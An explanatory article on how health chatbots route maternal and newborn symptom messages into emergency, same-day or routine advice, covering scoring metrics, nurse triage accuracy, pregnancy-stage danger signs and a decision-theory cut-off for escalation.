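# Safety routing in health chatbots: separating same-day care advice from emergency escalation

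## Urgency tiers and what a safety router decides

Health chatbots answer questions about symptoms, medicines, pregnancy and newborn care, often over a messaging service such as WhatsApp. Most users want information, but a few need a clinician within hours or an ambulance at once. The chatbot's safety router assigns each message to an urgency tier, a level of advice on how soon the person should see a clinician. The tier determines what kind of reply the chatbot sends.

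A basic router has three outcomes. In the emergency tier, the chatbot advises the user to get emergency care immediately. In the same-day tier, it advises the user to see a clinician today, without an ambulance or a trip to the emergency department. Pass-through means neither is needed, so the chatbot answers the question normally. Escalation means assigning a question to either of the two urgent tiers.

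Suppose a woman writes, "I'm pregnant and my belly hurts since this morning, what should I do?" She doesn't mention her gestational age (the number of weeks since the first day of her last menstrual period), how bad the pain is, whether it comes and goes, or whether she is bleeding. The cause could be constipation or a stretched ligament, but it could also be preterm labour or a placenta separating from the wall of the womb.

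Suppose a pregnant woman tells a chatbot that she has abdominal pain. If the chatbot sends her to a hospital immediately and the cause is constipation, she pays for an unnecessary journey, takes a place in a crowded emergency department and may take the next warning less seriously. If it explains that mild aches are common in pregnancy and suggests rest, but the placenta is separating, it delays treatment that she and the baby need by hours. The compromise of telling her to see a clinician today is wrong in both cases, because it is too slow for a separating placenta and leads to an unneeded appointment for constipation.

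Under-triage is advice that is less urgent than the case required, and over-triage is advice that is more urgent. To count either one, testers need to compare the router's tier with a reference label, which is the tier clinicians assigned to the test case.

### Before and after the text generation

Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, describe a chatbot with a safety router for pregnant women and new mothers in India. Fixed rules first search the message for its life stage (pregnancy, the period after birth, or a newborn) and any mention of the week. The router then combines rules that detect explicit signs of crisis with a search by meaning, so that an indirect or colloquial description of a symptom can also trigger it. If the router escalates, the user receives a template reply that clinicians wrote in advance. Otherwise, the system retrieves passages from a collection of maternal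 health guidelines, and a large language model uses them to write an answer.

The router comes first because a chatbot can do harm without saying anything false. For example, an accurate, friendly paragraph about common aches is the wrong kind of reply to someone who should be going to hospital.

MATRI also checks the drafted answer, and if it indicates elevated risk, the system can discard it and send an escalation template instead. Jha and colleagues recorded 263 escalations across 450 test messages, and this second check accounted for 160 of them. A score for such a system therefore measures the router and the later check together, which can hide how much the router misses by itself.

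### Where the tiers come from

Nurses have sorted telephone callers by urgency since at least the 1970s, and chatbot tiers are a condensed version of that sorting. Schmitt-Thompson Clinical Content publishes one established American set of written guidelines for it. Its *Office-Hours Telehealth Triage Protocols User's Guide* (2026) reports 268 guidelines for adults and 265 for children, most of them for a single complaint, such as cough or vomiting.

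The nurse picks the guideline that fits the main complaint and works down its list of questions, which are grouped by level of advice from most to least urgent. At the first "yes", the nurse gives that group's advice and stops asking questions, because whoever examines the patient can take the rest of the history. If a caller needs two guidelines, such as one for pregnancy and one for a back injury after a fall, the nurse follows the more urgent result. Nurses may use their judgement to raise the level, for instance when the caller lives far from care, but the guide discourages lowering it.

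Small differences in a caller's answers can change how urgently they need care. Under the guideline for abdominal pain in women, a caller with mild to moderate pain that has been constant for more than two hours should go to an emergency department or urgent care centre now, or to the office now if the practice prefers. A caller whose mild pain has come and gone for more than 48 hours should have an appointment today or tomorrow. A pregnant caller would start in the separate pregnancy set, but the example shows what is missing from the message about belly pain. A nurse can ask whether the pain is constant, but a router that reads only one message does not have the answer, so its designers must choose whether a missing answer counts as "no", triggers a follow-up question, or makes the advice more urgent.

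The same publisher has an after-hours edition for adults. While building software that executes the guidelines, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) listed the edition's levels of advice and their deadlines in *ALLMTS*. The guidelines have no three-tier version, so the right-hand column below shows where each level would fall under the definitions above.

| Advice | Deadline | Nearest router tier |
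|---|---|---|
| Call 911 for an ambulance | Now | Emergency |
| Go to the emergency department, or to labour and delivery | Now | Emergency |
| Go to the emergency department or urgent care, or let the patient's doctor decide | 1 hour | Unclear |
| Call the patient's own doctor | 1 hour | Unclear |
| See a clinician | 4 hours | Same-day |
| See or call the patient's own doctor | 24 hours | Same-day |
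| See the patient's own doctor | 3 days, or 2 weeks | Pass-through |
| Care for yourself at home | None | Pass-through |

"Same-day" thus covers at least two deadlines, four hours and 24 hours, and arguably a third of one hour. The publisher's coarser grouping is just as wide, with an "urgent" band that runs from a call to the doctor within the hour to a visit within a day. A router with one same-day template has to give everyone in this range the same instruction. English urgent care providers separate care within 4 to 6 hours from "same-day care within 24 h", while a Swiss children's line treats anything that needs a doctor within 12 hours as urgent. The wording of the deadline also matters, because at nine in the evening "within 24 hours" allows a visit tomorrow afternoon, while "today" leaves three hours in which most clinics are closed.

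### Scoring a router

The invented counts below come from an imaginary test of 100 messages. Rows give the reference label and columns give the router's output.

| Reference label | Emergency | Same-day | Pass-through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 12 | 17 | 1 | 30 |
| Same-day | 14 | 14 | 2 | 30 |
| Pass-through | 1 | 5 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 27 | 36 | 37 | 100 |

With the two urgent tiers combined, 60 messages needed escalation and the router escalated 57 of them. Its escalation recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is therefore 57/60, or 95%. Precision is the share of escalated messages that needed escalation. The router escalated 63 messages in all, so its precision is 57/63, or 90%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 93% and drops quickly if either is poor. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages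 that the router escalated, 6/40 or 15%. Specificity is the remaining 85%.

The router's exact-tier accuracy, the share of messages it puts in the right tier, is (12 + 14 + 34)/100, or 60%, even though the figures above look good. Under-triage, the cells to the right of the diagonal, is (17 + 1 + 2)/100, or 20%, and over-triage, the cells to the left, is also 20%. Of the 30 people who needed an ambulance or an emergency department at once, the router sent 12 there and told 17 to see somebody today. Escalation recall counts those 17 as successes. Moving them, and the 14 same-day cases wrongly sent to emergency care, to the correct tiers would raise exact-tier accuracy to 91% without changing recall, precision, F1 or the false-alarm rate.

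Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance using the formula κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if two raters assigned tiers at random, each in their own overall proportions. A κ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In the table, p_o is 0.60 and p_e is 0.30 × 0.27 + 0.30 × 0.36 + 0.40 × 0.37, or about 0.34, so κ is 0.40. Merging the two urgent tiers raises the same router's κ to 0.81.

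A kappa means little without knowing how wide the urgency tiers are. *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)*, a 2026 evaluation in an emergency eye clinic, reports a kappa of 0.22 between two ophthalmologists who used narrow tiers. It compares this with a kappa of 0.91 between another eye tool and its reference standard, and suggests that the wider tiers in that work may explain the difference.

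The difference between detecting urgency and grading it also appears in real tests. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* compared Omaolo, a Finnish online symptom checker, with a nurse's judgement on 877 assessments. The two matched exactly in 53.7%, yet the study rated 97.6% as safe. A 2026 review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, counts 151 of the same 877 assessments as under-triaged, so at least 130 of those must have been rated safe. The review found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% across studies. Part of that spread may come from differing definitions, since the study with the lowest rate used a stricter one limited to harm.

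Precision also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of urgent cases in the test. Urgent cases make up 60% of the invented table but are rare in live use. Jha and colleagues' system sent a template reply 17 times across 781 real questions from users in India. If 20 of every 1,000 messages need escalation and the router's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, it escalates 19 of the 20 urgent messages and 147 of the other 980. Precision falls from 90% to about 11%.

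### How accurately nurses do this

Telephone triage is the natural comparison for a safety router, and its record is mixed. *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services* (Lake, Georgiou and colleagues, 2017) covers ten systematic reviews. In one, the share of appropriate advice ranged from 44% to 98% across studies, with a median of 75%. Another found that triage was safe for 97% of real patients on average, but for only 46% in studies where actors played high-risk callers.

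Those last two figures are compatible because most real callers are not in danger. Nearly any advice is safe for them, so an average over all calls reveals little about the few who are in danger. English records show the same effect. In *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage*, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) followed 98,946 calls that a non-clinical call handler assessed first and a clinician, typically a nurse, assessed again. Only 1.7% met their definition of potential under-triage at the second assessment. But emergency department staff put 3,003 of these patients in the two most urgent categories on arrival, and the clinician on the telephone had judged that 16.4% of those 3,003 could wait more than six hours. The under-triage is only "potential" because some patients will have got worse after the call.

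These data show a trade-off between safety and efficiency. With advice to get care within six hours as the cut-off, sensitivity for a later emergency visit was 93.5% for the call handlers and 80.4% for the clinicians. With a one-hour cut-off, specificity was 65.4% for the call handlers and 97.7% for the clinicians. *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage conducted by general practitioners* (Graversen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) found a smaller trade-off in Denmark, where a panel of physicians assessed 1,294 recorded calls. Nurses with decision software under-triaged 3.7% of calls and over-triaged 9.1%. General practitioners, who had no such software, under-triaged 7.3% and over-triaged 4.3%.

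Triage accuracy also depends heavily on whether the nurse has to draw the facts out of the caller. Janiszewski and colleagues report that a panel of five expert nurses chose the right advice 94.4% of the time on 50 written scenarios that contained all the necessary detail. The Dutch study *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling at Dutch out of hours centres* used undercover actors, who called 17 telephone centres with moderate and low-urgency complaints. Staff asked on average 21% of the questions that the agreed standard required, reached the right outcome in 58% of calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%. The settings differ too much for a clean comparison, but the results suggest that a score on complete written cases may not predict performance on short messages from patients.

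Nurses also disagree with one another, mostly about cases in the middle of the scale. Vicovaro, Mignemi and colleagues (2025), in *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds*, played 15 recorded emergency calls to 21 nurses at the dispatch centre in Venice. The study examined whether they would send a vehicle under emergency conditions, a decision close to the line between a router's two urgent tiers. The average kappa was 0.47 between nurses and 0.61 between nurses and two reference experts, even after the analysis removed differences in how cautious the nurses were. All the nurses agreed with the experts on four calls, which the experts had rated as clearly trivial or clearly grave. On one call that the experts had rated 5 out of 10, only 29% of the nurses agreed with them.

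Triage at a hospital in Botswana was also less reliable just below the emergency level, even though the nurses could see the patient. In *The effectiveness of the South African Triage Toll use*, agreement between nurses and an expert panel reached a kappa of 0.6 for both the emergency and routine categories, but 0.2 for "very urgent", the category after emergency.

Decision software helps make triage consistent within a service but can make it less consistent between services. *Consistency of decision support software-integrated telephone triage and associated factors* (Islam, Sabbe and colleagues, 2021) describes a Belgian study in which nurses' urgency ratings matched the experts' in 93.4% of cases right after training and in 98.5% some months later. It also describes a British study in which nurses on four different systems triaged the same 119 low-urgency scenarios, and the share sent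 to an emergency department ranged from 22% to 44%. Decisions also vary widely between clinicians who use the same software. Sexton and colleagues estimated from the English records a roughly sixteenfold difference in the odds of potential under-triage across the middle 95% of clinicians.

If trained people disagree this much, the reference label is itself uncertain. In *Ease pediatric emergency department crowding in Switzerland with high-quality telephone triage*, Schmitz-Grosz, Sommer-Meyer and colleagues (2025) asked hospital staff to judge the advice that a children's telephone line had given to 556 patients who then came in. The staff found it appropriate in 78.2% of cases. A second panel, of telemedicine specialists, listened to the recordings and raised the figure to 91.7%. That panel reviewed only the cases that the hospital had marked as wrong, so the score could not fall. Some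 of the researchers also work for the company that runs the line. Despite these limitations, the two groups reached different judgments about the same advice.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Clinical guidance gives the right urgency tier for a symptom once the facts are known, including the week of pregnancy, and maternity units have their own triage scales for this. Guidance is less helpful when facts are missing. Decision theory then gives a rule for when to send someone to hospital anyway, based on the chance that the case is serious and the harm each possible mistake would cause.

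Testing can show whether a particular router follows such rules. A labelled benchmark measures how often the router's decisions match clinicians' labels for a set of messages, though the result depends on the quality of the labels and the mix of cases. Tests with vignettes, which are complete written patient cases, show whether a system can grade urgency when it has all the information it needs, and researchers can change one detail at a time to see what affects the answer. Tests with incomplete messages are closer to what users type and show whether a system responds with a follow-up question, a guess or cautious advice.

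None of these can establish that patients fare better. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital and AI-assisted triage and found that the models were good at ranking patients by risk. In four studies of adults in emergency departments, a patient who later deteriorated or needed critical care received a higher risk score than one who did not about 87% of the time. They caution that this does not establish better decisions at the cut-off a service would use, or better outcomes. Measuring outcomes requires trials with users and records from working services, which can show whether people followed the advice and what happened to them. Nurse telephone triage has a fair amount of such evidence. *Nurse-Led Telephone Triage in Contemporary Healthcare*, a 2026 review, reports that several systematic reviews found no sign that it raises deaths, hospital admissions or emergency referrals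 when nurses have proper protocols and decision support, though most of the underlying studies are observational.

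## Clinical guidance: how the stage of pregnancy changes the urgency of a symptom

Clinical guidance lists danger signs, the symptoms that need urgent care. In maternity care, the list changes during pregnancy and after birth because the likely causes change. Bleeding in the first weeks of pregnancy may mean an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb. Months later it may come from the placenta, and after birth it may come from the womb itself. A clinician who reads "I'm bleeding" needs to know whether the patient is pregnant or has recently given birth, and often the week, before deciding how urgently the patient needs care.

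Several of the week limits below come from the *Maternal Fetal Triage Index (MFTI)* of AWHONN, the American association of obstetric and newborn nurses. Nurses in maternity units use the index to decide which woman a doctor or midwife should examine first. Its five priorities run from 1 (immediately) to 5 (a planned visit or a request such as a repeat prescription).

### Where the advice changes

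Light bleeding is common in early pregnancy, and the advice from NICE, which writes national guidelines for England, changes at six weeks. A woman who is less than six weeks pregnant, has no pain and has no risk factor such as a previous ectopic pregnancy can wait at home and repeat the pregnancy test after 7 to 10 days. A scan that early is often inconclusive. From six weeks, or if the length of the pregnancy is unknown, she needs a referral to an early pregnancy unit. For every symptom, a router needs a similar rule that covers cases where the week of pregnancy is unknown.

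Late in pregnancy, the womb receives more than half a litre of blood a minute, so a placenta that separates early or lies across the cervix can cause dangerous blood loss very quickly. AWHONN gives priority 1 to haemorrhage or signs of a separating placenta, and priority 2 to active bleeding at any week and spotting before 34 weeks. Close to the due date, a little blood-streaked mucus is a normal sign that labour is near.

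Other symptoms also affect how urgent the bleeding is. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a system that flags emergencies for the nurses of a WhatsApp service. Its rules treat abdominal pain with bleeding as an emergency, but not abdominal pain alone. On AWHONN's index, the woman with belly pain in the earlier message fits priority 1 if her placenta is separating, 2 if the pain is severe, 3 if she is in early labour at 35 weeks, and 4 if she is constipated.

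Severe headache with blurred vision or flashing lights can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of the placenta that damages the mother's blood vessels and raises her blood pressure. Pre-eclampsia rarely appears before 20 weeks, so at 10 weeks the same symptoms are more likely to be a migraine. A sudden, very severe headache is still an emergency in anyone. After 20 weeks, the risk is that pre-eclampsia will cause seizures or a stroke, and Jha and colleagues place severe headache with visual changes in MATRI's emergency tier.

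AWHONN's priority for contractions and leaking fluid drops twice as pregnancy advances. Before 34 weeks, either symptom is priority 2. From 34 weeks to 36 weeks and 6 days, early signs of labour or leaking fluid are priority 3, and from 37 weeks they are priority 4, the same as constipation and nausea. These limits follow the baby's development. Before about 34 weeks, the lungs often lack surfactant, the substance that keeps the air sacs open. Steroid injections for the mother speed up its production but take a day or more to have their full effect, so reaching hospital a few hours earlier can matter. By 37 weeks, most babies can breathe and feed without help. After 34 weeks, a woman with regular contractions or leaking fluid is still priority 2 if she is expecting twins, the baby is breech or the placenta covers the cervix.

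The nurse assigns priority 4 to women who are already in the maternity unit, so it isn't a reason for a woman at 38 weeks to ignore leaking fluid at home. She should still call the unit that day, because the risk of infection rises the longer it has been since her waters broke.

After the birth, the urgency of bleeding depends on how many days have passed. Some bleeding is normal for up to about six weeks, provided it gets lighter. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns women about soaking a pad within an hour or passing clots larger than an egg. The risk of heavy bleeding is greatest in the first 24 hours, when the womb may fail to contract around open blood vessels, but infection or a retained piece of placenta can cause it weeks later. A rule that ignores this pattern raises false alarms. Jagga and colleagues report that TRACE flagged a woman who was still bleeding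 a month after a caesarean, which they counted as a false alarm. The rule had covered any prolonged bleeding, and the remedy was to narrow it.

Pre-eclampsia can also begin after birth, mostly within days but sometimes up to six weeks later, even in women whose blood pressure was normal throughout pregnancy. AWHONN's warning card for new mothers advises calling 911 immediately only for symptoms such as chest pain and seizures. It advises women with heavy bleeding, or a bad headache with vision changes, to call their healthcare provider first and go to an emergency department if nobody answers. A three-tier router has no equivalent of calling the provider first. MATRI and TRACE both treat heavy bleeding as an emergency.

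Emergency departments can also miss the connection between a headache and a birth several weeks earlier. The Emergency Nurses Association and AWHONN's *Emergency Care for Patients During Pregnancy and the Postpartum Period* (2025) calls for emergency staff to check both pregnant and recently pregnant patients for early warning signs. The University of Illinois Chicago's *Perinatal Triage Algorithm* (2025) has staff ask whether the patient is pregnant or has been within the last year. A chatbot that asks only "Are you pregnant?" would miss some women who have recently given birth.

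The urgency of a baby's fever depends on the baby's age. Young babies have immature immune systems, and a serious infection may cause few other signs at first. NICE classes a temperature of 38 °C or more as high risk in a baby under three months, and asks for a face-to-face assessment within two hours even when nothing looks immediately life-threatening. In an older child who is drinking and alert, the same temperature usually needs no urgent visit. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a lower fever threshold of 37.5 °C for newborns, and also lists a temperature below 35.5 °C as a danger sign.

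None of these bodies sorts its advice into a router's three tiers, so the table gives the closest tier and counts "go to the maternity unit now" as emergency advice.

| Symptom | Stage or circumstance | Nearest router tier |
|---|---|---|
| Light bleeding without pain or risk factors | Under 6 weeks | Pass-through, with a repeat test |
| Light bleeding | 6 weeks to mid-pregnancy, or early with the week unknown | Same-day |
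| Bleeding heavier than spotting | Second half of pregnancy | Emergency |
| Reduced fetal movement | Before the mid-pregnancy scan | Pass-through |
| Reduced fetal movement | After that scan, under 22 weeks | Same-day |
| Reduced fetal movement | From 22 weeks | Emergency in Wales; disputed |
| Severe headache with visual changes | Under 20 weeks | Same-day; emergency if sudden |
| Severe headache with visual changes | 20 weeks to 6 weeks after birth | Emergency |
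| Early contractions or leaking fluid | Under 37 weeks | Emergency |
| Early contractions or leaking fluid | From 37 weeks | Same-day |
| Bleeding after birth that is getting lighter | First 6 weeks | Pass-through |
| Bleeding after birth that soaks a pad in an hour | Any day | Emergency |
| Fever of 38 °C or more | Baby under 3 months | Emergency |
| Fever of 38 °C or more | Older child, otherwise well | Pass-through |

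### Maternity triage scales

Hospitals also have to sort pregnant women by urgency when they arrive, and general emergency scales do this poorly. Pregnancy raises a healthy woman's resting pulse and lowers her blood pressure, so readings that would worry staff in another patient may be normal for her. General scales also include no assessment of the unborn baby. Kenyon, Hewison and colleagues (2017), in *The design and implementation of an obstetric triage system*, describe a system designed for pregnant women, the Birmingham Symptom-specific Obstetric Triage System (BSOTS). A midwife assesses each woman within 15 minutes of arrival, follows one of eight charts for the most common complaints and assigns a colour that sets the deadline for the next assessment.

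To test agreement, Kenyon and colleagues gave 30 midwives eight written scenarios each, with the charts to hand.

| BSOTS level | Next assessment | Answers that matched the intended level |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Immediately | 100% |
| Orange | Within 15 minutes | 97% |
| Yellow | Within 1 hour | 68% |
| Green | Within 4 hours | 98% |

Only 22 of the 240 answers were wrong, but 15 of those concerned one scenario, a woman with reduced fetal movement whose intended level was yellow. Half the midwives moved her up to orange. They all had the same chart and facts, so they disagreed about how much the symptom should worry them. Reduced fetal movement accounted for 19% of visits in the unit's records.

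AWHONN's index sets no deadlines for the doctor or midwife. *The Maternal Fetal Triage Index (MFTI)* (2022), an AWHONN FAQ, suggests ten minutes for the nurse's assessment and leaves each hospital to set the other time limits. A priority level therefore ranks women within one hospital and doesn't translate directly into "now" or "today" for someone at home.

Agreement on the index was moderate. *Interrater Reliability Testing of the Maternal Fetal Triage Index* (2015) compared ten nurses' ratings of 211 women with a research nurse's, and they matched for 154 women (73%). The weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.65, above the study's target of 0.60. Moudi, Iravani and colleagues (2020), in *Obstetric triage systems*, required 0.70 and so rated the index's reliability insufficient. They also rated the evidence very low quality, because one nurse saw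 the woman in person while the other rated her later from her record. They rated the reliability of BSOTS sufficient, on low-quality evidence. *An interrater reliability study on the Gothenburg obstetric triage system* reports a somewhat higher kappa for a Swedish scale, 0.78, with similar exact agreement (69.6%) on 30 paper cases, although seven of the 13 raters were nurses with no obstetric experience.

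The six studies in Moudi and colleagues' review examined only whether raters agreed and whether experts found the content suitable, not whether the levels predicted which women or babies would come to harm. Later hospital reports suggest that the index may speed up treatment. AWHONN cites a large urban hospital where women with severe pre-eclampsia received magnesium, which prevents seizures, more quickly after staff adopted the index.

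A chatbot cannot apply much of either scale, because the upper levels depend on measurements. For BSOTS, the midwife takes the woman's temperature, pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, feels her abdomen and listens to the baby's heart. On AWHONN's index, a blood pressure of 160/110 or more is priority 1 even without symptoms, while a reading from 140/90 is priority 2 with symptoms and priority 3 without. A baby's heart rate above 160 beats a minute is priority 2, and no detectable heartbeat is priority 1. A woman with a cuff at home can type in her blood pressure, but nobody can reliably report a fetal heart rate from home, and Welsh guidance is that women should not try with a home Doppler device. The symptoms a chatbot can ask about only partly replace these measurements, so a woman whose message suggests priority 3 could be priority 1 on arrival.

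### How well anyone knows the week

Clinicians set the due date 280 days after the last period began, which assumes that the woman ovulated on day 14 of a 28-day cycle. This date is wrong if her cycles are longer, she misremembers when her last period began, or she mistook bleeding in early pregnancy for a period. A woman who conceives while breastfeeding, before her periods have returned, has no recent period to count from.

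An ultrasound scan in the first 14 weeks is the most accurate alternative to dating a pregnancy from the last period. Its error is about five to seven days, because embryos grow at nearly the same rate. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) says only about half of women accurately recall their last period. It cites a trial in which 40% of women who had an early scan were given a new due date because the scan date and the period date differed by more than five days.

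Babies vary more in size as they grow, so a later scan dates a pregnancy less accurately. ACOG recommends changing the due date only when the dates based on the scan and the last period differ by more than the following amounts.

| Age at the scan, by last period | Difference that changes the date |
|---|---|
| Up to 8 weeks 6 days | More than 5 days |
| 9 weeks to 15 weeks 6 days | More than 7 days |
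| 16 weeks to 21 weeks 6 days | More than 10 days |
| 22 weeks to 27 weeks 6 days | More than 14 days |
| 28 weeks or later | More than 21 days |

Where early scans are rare, errors in dating a pregnancy go uncorrected in the first months, and a later scan can correct only large ones. WHO recommends one scan before 24 weeks, but many women in poorer regions first see a midwife later than that or attend a clinic without an ultrasound machine. A late scan can also make a poorly growing baby look younger than it is. After 28 weeks, a scan's margin of error is three weeks, the same as the gap between AWHONN's limits at 34 and 37 weeks.

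Suppose a woman's last period began on 1 March, and on 16 November she tells a chatbot that she is leaking fluid. Counting from that date, she is 260 days, or 37 weeks and 1 day, pregnant, and the table above puts her in the same-day tier. But her cycles usually last 42 days, so she probably ovulated around day 28, two weeks later than the calendar method assumes. An early scan would have put her at 35 weeks and 1 day, which moves her from priority 4 to priority 3 on AWHONN's index and from same-day to emergency in the table. If the router relies on the date she gives, it will under-triage her even though it applies its rule correctly.

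When the week of pregnancy is uncertain, the safer assumption depends on the symptom, so a designer can't always assume the earlier week. Overestimating the week is dangerous for contractions and leaking fluid, but underestimating it delays care for light bleeding around six weeks or reduced movement around 22 weeks. A router can instead use decision theory to weigh the tiers by how likely each date is. After birth, the baby's age is much easier to establish because most parents know the date.

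### Reduced fetal movement: today or now?

Experts differ over reduced fetal movement even when they agree on the week of pregnancy. Reduced movement is a concern because a baby short of oxygen may move less to conserve it. *Altered Fetal Movements*, the Welsh national guideline (Adamson, Shaw and Little, 2026), puts the first movements a woman can feel at between 16 and 24 weeks, usually later in a first pregnancy. A woman who feels no movement at 12 weeks therefore has no reason to worry. Once movements begin, they become more frequent until about 32 weeks and should then stay roughly level until the birth.

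Later in pregnancy, no set number of kicks separates a healthy baby from one in trouble. *Perinatal outcomes of reduced fetal movements*, an observational study, notes that no formal definition has proved better than the mother's own sense that something has changed. A chatbot can ask her about this, but her answer is a weak signal. Adamson and colleagues report that up to 18% of pregnancies involve a worry about reduced movement, and about 70% of those end normally. They also report that up to 55% of women who have a stillbirth noticed reduced movement beforehand.

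In this guidance, the response to reduced fetal movements depends on the week of pregnancy. The symptom is not considered significant until after the routine mid-pregnancy scan. Between that scan and 22 weeks, a midwife should listen for the heartbeat, in the community if possible, and arrange a same-day scan if she cannot hear it. From 22 weeks, the woman should go to a maternity assessment unit, and from 26 weeks staff there also record the baby's heart rate electronically. Staff who take her call must not offer an appointment for later in the day or suggest that she lie down with a cold drink and wait. Ireland has a later threshold but the same urgency. HSE's *Reduced Fetal Movements* (2024) tells women who are at least 28 weeks pregnant to go to the maternity unit immediately. Most women know their baby's usual pattern of movement by then, according to *Development of a core outcome set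 (COS)*.

The two Indian systems triage reduced fetal movement differently. Jha and colleagues list "Baby moving less than usual" as a same-day case in MATRI, without specifying a week of pregnancy. In TRACE, Jagga and colleagues classify reduced movement as an emergency only in the second and third trimesters. By the Welsh guideline, MATRI's tier is too low from 22 weeks on, because "see a clinician today" permits the later appointment that the guideline forbids. TRACE's rule matches the guideline from 22 weeks but starts too early. The second trimester begins at about 14 weeks, when many women have yet to feel any movement, so a first-time mother at 15 weeks who worries that she can't feel the baby could trigger an emergency flag for something normal.

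Part of the disagreement comes from how the systems work. TRACE's clinicians could only label a message as emergency or non-emergency. TRACE also flags messages to nurses, who can overrule it before anyone tells the woman to travel. MATRI sends its template straight to the user, so a false alarm is more likely to send her on an unnecessary journey. The British and Irish advice also falls between same-day care and emergency escalation. The woman should leave now, but she needs a maternity unit, and an ordinary emergency department may not have the staff or equipment to check the baby.

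Access to care is another possible reason to prefer the lower tier. The Welsh guideline assumes that a woman can phone a maternity unit at any hour, be assessed within 15 minutes of arrival and pay nothing. In a rural Indian district, the nearest place that can record a baby's heart rate may be hours away, and the family may have to pay for transport and lose a day's wages. A nearby health centre could at least listen for the heartbeat that day. But distance is also a reason to leave sooner, and a woman three hours from hospital who reads "today" in the late afternoon may reasonably wait until morning. A better template would tell her to leave now and name the kind of facility she needs, with the nearest clinic as a fallback. It would also need a cutoff in weeks of pregnancy, set between the mid-pregnancy scan and 28 weeks.

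Published guidance cannot establish exactly where that limit belongs, because it rests largely on expert consensus. Adamson and colleagues describe the Welsh guideline as a consensus of the country's maternity units, informed by the available evidence and by practice in England. PSANZ's *DFM Clinical Practice Guideline* (2017), written for Australia and New Zealand, also relies mainly on consensus because high-quality studies are lacking. Such consensus reflects which tier experienced clinicians would defend, which is enough to score a router against local practice but not to estimate how many babies survive because their mothers went at once instead of later that day.

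Consensus can also hide how much the experts disagreed at first. *Content Validity Testing of the Maternal Fetal Triage Index* reports that 12 of the 61 draft items failed the first round of expert review because reviewers disputed the condition or its priority. After revisions, three of 69 failed.

The outcome data support prompt reporting but don't establish a deadline. *Implementation of uniform information on fetal movement in a Norwegian population* notes that long delays in reporting reduced movement are associated with deaths around birth. That association may reflect other differences between the women rather than the delay itself, and evidence about delays of days is little help in choosing between now and this evening. Adamson and colleagues also discuss AFFIRM, a large trial of standard care for women who report reduced movement, including earlier delivery for some. It led to more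 intervention and more admissions to newborn units without reducing deaths. AFFIRM shows that more vigilance can have downsides without a measurable benefit, but because it tested a whole package of care, it doesn't show that arriving quickly is useless.

Urgent advice also brings in many more women. In *Reduced fetal movements and perinatal outcome*, Jonasson, Ladfors and Carlsson studied a Swedish hospital after new national guidelines took effect in 2016. Visits for reduced movement were 690% higher in 2018 than in 2003, and the guidelines can explain only part of that rise. By 2018, about one in five pregnant women there had come in with the symptom at least once, and doctors were 1.7 times as likely to induce labour in these women as in the others.

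## Decision theory: where to set the line between same-day and emergency care

Many women who go to hospital after urgent advice about reduced fetal movement find that their babies are well. Whether too many go depends on how bad an unneeded visit is compared with a dangerous delay. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, turns this comparison into a cut-off probability. When the probability of an emergency is above the cut-off, the router should send the user to emergency care instead of recommending a same-day appointment.

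### Deriving the cut-off

Let p be the probability that the user needs emergency care. D is the harm caused by delay if she needs it but the chatbot tells her to see a clinician today. U is the extra harm of an unnecessary emergency visit compared with a same-day appointment. Both can include injury, lost time and money, but they must be measured on the same scale.

Same-day advice does harm only if she needs emergency care, so its expected cost is pD. Emergency advice is wasteful only if she doesn't, so its expected cost is (1 − p)U. The router should therefore choose the emergency tier when pD > (1 − p)U, which rearranges to

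p > U / (U + D).

If a dangerous delay is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, D = 20U and the cut-off is 1/21, or about 4.8%. The router should then send someone to hospital even if there is only a one in twenty chance that they need to be there.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the same rule for drug treatment. Under their rule, as presented in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Replacing B with D and H with U gives the router's cut-off.

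D covers only the harm that arriving sooner would prevent. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, and a heart attack is as bad as the side effect, only patients with a heart attack risk above 10% should take it. If it prevents a fifth, the cut-off falls to 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice. If p is the chance that the placenta is separating, D has to be an average over all separations, including those that would have ended well despite the delay. If p is the chance of serious harm, it already accounts for those cases, and D shouldn't be reduced for them again.

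With three tiers, the best advice can be wrong whichever condition the patient has. Suppose the pregnant woman with belly pain has a 2% chance of a separating placenta and otherwise has constipation. Let the loss be 0.2U for an unneeded same-day appointment, 1.2U in total for an unneeded emergency visit, and 40U for pass-through if the placenta is separating. The expected losses are then 1.18U for emergency advice, 0.80U for pass-through and 0.60U for same-day advice. With these values, same-day advice has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of a separating placenta is between about 1% and 4.8%.

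### Who bears the costs

The mother and baby bear most of D. U is spread more widely. The woman pays for the journey and may lose a day's wages, her family has to manage without her, and other patients may wait longer. The chatbot's operator bears neither directly, but a missed emergency can lead to a lawsuit, while a wasted journey rarely does. The operator therefore has some reason to set the cut-off lower than its users would want.

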